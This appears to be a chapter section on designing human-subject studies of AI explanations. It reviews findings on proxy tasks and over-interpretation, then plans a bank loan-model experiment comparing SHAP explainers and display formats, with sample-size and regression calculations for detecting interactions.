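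## Choosing questions and planning a study that separates the two

Suppose the bank shows two groups the same kind of bar chart, one with accurate scores and one with wrong scores, and asks which feature lowered the applicant's score most. Both groups should do equally well, because the right answer is whatever the chart shows. If the bank then asks them to predict the model's next decision, the group with accurate scores should do better. A study can detect a difference in content or presentation only if that difference affects how well people answer its questions.

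### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned early about the choice of task. Their participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw 24 photographs of meals. In a forward simulation task, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would call it fatty. In a decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

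Everyone who saw explanations got one kind for half of the questions and another kind for the other half. One kind showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

| Task | Outcome | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
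| | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the photographs in one task and the ingredient lists in the other. In the decision task, they preferred the explanation that did less to protect them from the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can just accept the recommendation.

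The experiments are better evidence against ratings than against forward simulation, because the reversal was in trust and preference, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task. The forward simulation task was also a poor test of the explanations. Someone who ignored them and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, but participants did so only 64% of the time. Since photographs and ingredient lists differ in both content and presentation, neither task can show which of the two mattered.

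Ratings are a poor main outcome for another reason too: in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, they tracked accuracy only when the heatmaps were exact.

In decision tasks, people may not read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of the participants who saw an attention test hidden in the explanations failed it. Participants still improved from 65.5% correct before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The researchers concede that they hid the test too well. But if most people only glance at an explanation, a decision study may find no effect of content, however informative the explanation is.

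### What people infer from missing information

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people about what an explanation states and what it leaves open. The participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four explanations of a model that predicted disease risk from seven health measurements. They judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

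One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The chart shows whether glucose is the most important measurement, but not whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't indicate whether a measurement raises or lowers it. The right answer to the statement about body mass index and insulin was therefore "cannot infer".

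| Explanation | Display | Correct on stated information | Correct on missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions as two measurements vary | Two-dimensional plot | 85% | 24% |
| Overall importance of each measurement | Bar chart | 68% | 20% |
| Counterfactual | Sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | Equation or tree | 50% | 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the 39%, and their regression implies the other three figures in the last column. Random guessing would score 33%, so people did worse than guessing with three of the explanations. They drew definite conclusions that the explanation did not support. People who drew such conclusions from the bar chart or the model itself were also significantly more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell.

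Participants rated the plot and the bar chart as easier to understand than the other two explanations. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. Four explanations are limited evidence for this, because each had a different display and different statements, and some of the statements may have been more tempting than others. People who did well on stated information were not significantly better or worse at spotting missing information.

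It seems safer to accept the more basic finding that people can read a display correctly and still infer too much from it. This finding fits the earlier SHAP quiz on house prices, where nearly everyone made the same kind of mistake.

### Reading questions and inference questions

A reading question can be answered from the display, perhaps with some arithmetic. An inference question asks for a conclusion about the model that is not stated on the display. *SketchXplain* (2026), which tests sketches as explanations of image classifiers, makes this distinction. Its participants named the facial expression that a picture conveyed, and the paper distinguishes this task from predicting the AI's answer.

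The bank could use these questions:

| Question | Kind | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature lowered this applicant's score most? | Reading | Whatever the display shows |
| What did income and debt contribute together? | Reading, with arithmetic | Whatever the displayed scores add up to |
| Will the model approve this new applicant? | Inference | What the model does |
| From this display alone, what would happen to the score if debt grew? | Limits | "Can't say" |

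Reading questions are good for comparing displays, but they don't test whether the scores are correct. Inference questions can detect better content, but only if people can read it from the display, so a low score is hard to interpret when a study asks only inference questions. In the cancer-risk study, for instance, Rago and colleagues found that 72% of the public participants named the most important feature for at least three of four patients, even though recognition of what the percentages meant was near chance.

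The wording of the "can't say" option also matters. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), participants wrote "I cannot tell" if they could not find an answer with reasonable effort. That answer could mean that the information was missing, a fault of content, or hard to find, a fault of presentation. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (Small, Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate "can't say" and "don't know" answers for a loan quiz. The question bank should offer both and explain the difference.

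### A study of the loan model

Suppose the bank is choosing between two explainers, and between presenting the explanations as bar charts or as sentences. It wants to know which combination best teaches new staff to predict the model's output. Explainer A is exact SHAP, which averages over all 120 possible orders of the five features. Explainer B needs less computation because it averages over only two random orders.

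**Write the content down as data.** The bank picks 20 applications for practice and 20 for the test. For each practice application, one row of a file holds the applicant's details, the model's output and the scores from both explainers. The applicant with four missed payments might have these:

| Feature | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −21 | −14 |
| Income | +9 | +3 |
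| Current debt | −6 | −7 |
| Years in present job | +3 | +4 |
| Age of account | +1 | 0 |

Both columns add up to −14, because the steps in any single order add up to the gap between the output and the base value. The two explainers can therefore share the same instructions and number of rows. The bank can first train an agent on each set of scores, as in a SimEval, to see whether the two sets differ enough to be worth testing on people.

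The study plan should list the inferences that readers might draw from the explanations. From either display, a reader should be able to name the most harmful feature, compare any two features and add up their scores. After enough practice cases, the reader should also have some idea of how heavily the model penalises missed payments. The list should include inferences that a single explanation cannot support, such as the effect of a larger debt.

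A program turns each set of scores into two displays, one a bar chart with printed numbers and the other five template sentences. Both displays list the features in the same order, with the application form beside them.

To check that the charts and sentences convey the same information, the bank recruits about 20 people who won't take part in the main study. It gives half of them charts and half sentences, pays them for accuracy, and sets no time limit. They write down all five scores for several applicants and then work through the list of inferences. If one group can answer a question and the other answers "can't say", one display is probably missing something, and the bank should fix it. If both groups can answer but one takes twice as long, the bank should leave the displays alone, because the main study is meant to measure that kind of difference.

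This design has six groups. Four each get one combination of explainer and display. A fifth reads five placebic sentences, such as "The model took this applicant's missed payments into account", which add no information if the instructions have already listed the features. A sixth gets no explanation. The placebic sentences match the text explanations in length and form but not the charts, so they are a fair control only for the text groups.

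In the practice round, participants predict the decision on each application, then see the model's output and their group's explanation. In the test round, they predict decisions from the application forms alone, because the scores would reveal the answer. The bank should choose test cases on which common sense does little better than chance, including some that the model decides in surprising ways.

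Reading and limits questions come after the test, because asking them earlier would lead people to study the explanations more closely. Ratings come last. Everyone should pass a comprehension check before being assigned to a group, so that a confusing display can't cause exclusions in only one group.

The bank should pay a bonus for each correct prediction. In a pilot for their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues paid only for puzzles solved without errors, and found that people stopped being careful after making a mistake.

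### Sample size for an interaction

Suppose N people divide equally among the four combinations of explainer and display, and individual scores within each cell have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of content compares the half of the participants who got A with the half who got B. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is:

SE(main effect) = √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

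The interaction is (A chart − B chart) − (A text − B text). It combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, and their variances add up:

SE(interaction) = √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. A study's power, its chance of finding a significant result when the effect is real, depends on the size of the effect divided by its standard error. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, its standard error has to be halved to give the same power as for the main effect. That takes four times as many participants, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, its standard error has to be cut to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many.

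Gelman sets out this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He also calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too big.

For the bank, σ might be about 20 percentage points. The experimenters in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* planned for 17.3, but the figure was 23.7 among people with exact heatmaps. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a main effect of 8 points therefore takes (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 8)² = 196 people. The same calculation for interactions gives:

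| Gain from A in charts | Gain from A in sentences | Main effect | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 0 | 8 | 16 | 196 |
| 12 points | 4 points | 8 | 8 | 784 |
| 10 points | 6 points | 8 | 4 | 3,136 |

A reasonable compromise is 784 people across the four main groups and 196 in each of the two control groups, or 1,176 in all. Paying each person £3, the rate in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, would cost about £3,500 before bonuses and fees.

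These formulas assume that scores vary equally in every cell, which may be wrong if some people catch on and others never do. Simulation avoids this assumption. Researchers generate random data for many imaginary studies, fit the planned model to each, and count how often each effect is significant. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a guide from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, explains the method.

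### The regression and three possible results

The bank can estimate all three effects with one regression on the four main groups:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F + β₃(C × F) + error

C is +½ for explainer A and −½ for explainer B. F is +½ for charts and −½ for sentences. With this coding, β₁ is the average effect of content, β₂ the average effect of display, and β₃ the interaction. A's advantage is β₁ + ½β₃ in charts and β₁ − ½β₃ in sentences. Many programs code the groups as 0 and 1 instead, and then β₁ is the effect of content in sentences only.

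Here are three results that the bank might get, with accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points:

| Result | B, text | B, chart | A, text | A, chart | β₁ (content) | β₂ (display) | β₃ (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better scores help everywhere | 60 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Charts help whatever the scores | 60 | 68 | 61 | 69 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Better scores help only in charts | 60 | 61 | 62 | 73 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

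With 784 people, the 95% intervals extend about 2.8 points either side of the main effects and 5.6 points either side of the interaction.

If better scores help in both displays, the bank should buy explainer A whichever display its software uses. It shouldn't claim that A helps equally in both, because the interval for the interaction includes a 5-point difference in A's advantage between the displays.

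If charts help regardless of the scores they show, the bank can buy the cheaper explainer and draw its scores as charts. The interval for content runs from −1.8 to 3.8, so A's average advantage is probably less than 4 points. If the control groups, who see placebic sentences or no explanation, also score about 60%, then the sentences from either explainer taught people almost nothing.

If better scores help only in charts, A adds 12 points in a chart and about 2 in sentences. The bank should then report the two gains separately and buy A only if it will use charts.

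The evidence for an interaction has to come from β₃. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that researchers often infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. In this study, a 5-point gain with charts would be significant and a 3-point gain with sentences would not, but the gains differ by only 2 points, which is well within the margin of error.

Some test applications will be harder than others, so the bank may prefer to analyse each answer separately and give every participant and application its own baseline. Statistical programs usually analyse right-or-wrong answers on a log-odds scale, which can change the interaction. A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 80% to 90% are equal in percentage points, but the second is almost twice as large in log-odds. The bank should choose the scale before seeing the data, and percentage points are probably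 easier to act on.

### A plan for two groups

A team that can build and check only two versions should vary either the explainer or the display and keep the other fixed. If it hasn't chosen an explainer, it can compare two explainers' scores in the display it intends to use. If it has, it can show that explainer's scores in two displays. It should never compare one explainer's scores in a chart with another explainer's scores in sentences.

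With 98 people in each group, the team has an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. If the team split the same 196 people into four groups, it could estimate both main effects just as precisely, so a shortage of participants is not a good reason to drop to two groups. The time needed to design and check each extra version is a better reason.

Suppose the team shows both sets of scores as bar charts, and A wins by 9 points. The team can claim that people like its participants predicted this model's decisions better after practising with charts of A's scores than with charts of B's. It can't claim that A would also win if the scores were written out as sentences, or that charts are a good display. Nor can it claim that either explanation is better than none, because no group practised without one.

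Testing later whether the claim holds for explanations written in sentences could require many more participants. By Data Colada's calculation, if an effect is 70% smaller in the new condition, a study that needed 100 people across two groups needs 800 across four to detect the reduction.

If A and B score about the same, the team needs to know whether people could read the charts. A few reading questions at the end are easy to add and help answer this. If most people read the scores correctly, the extra accuracy of A's scores probably made little difference to what they learned. If most people misread them, the study has hardly tested the content, and the team should fix the chart before comparing explainers again.
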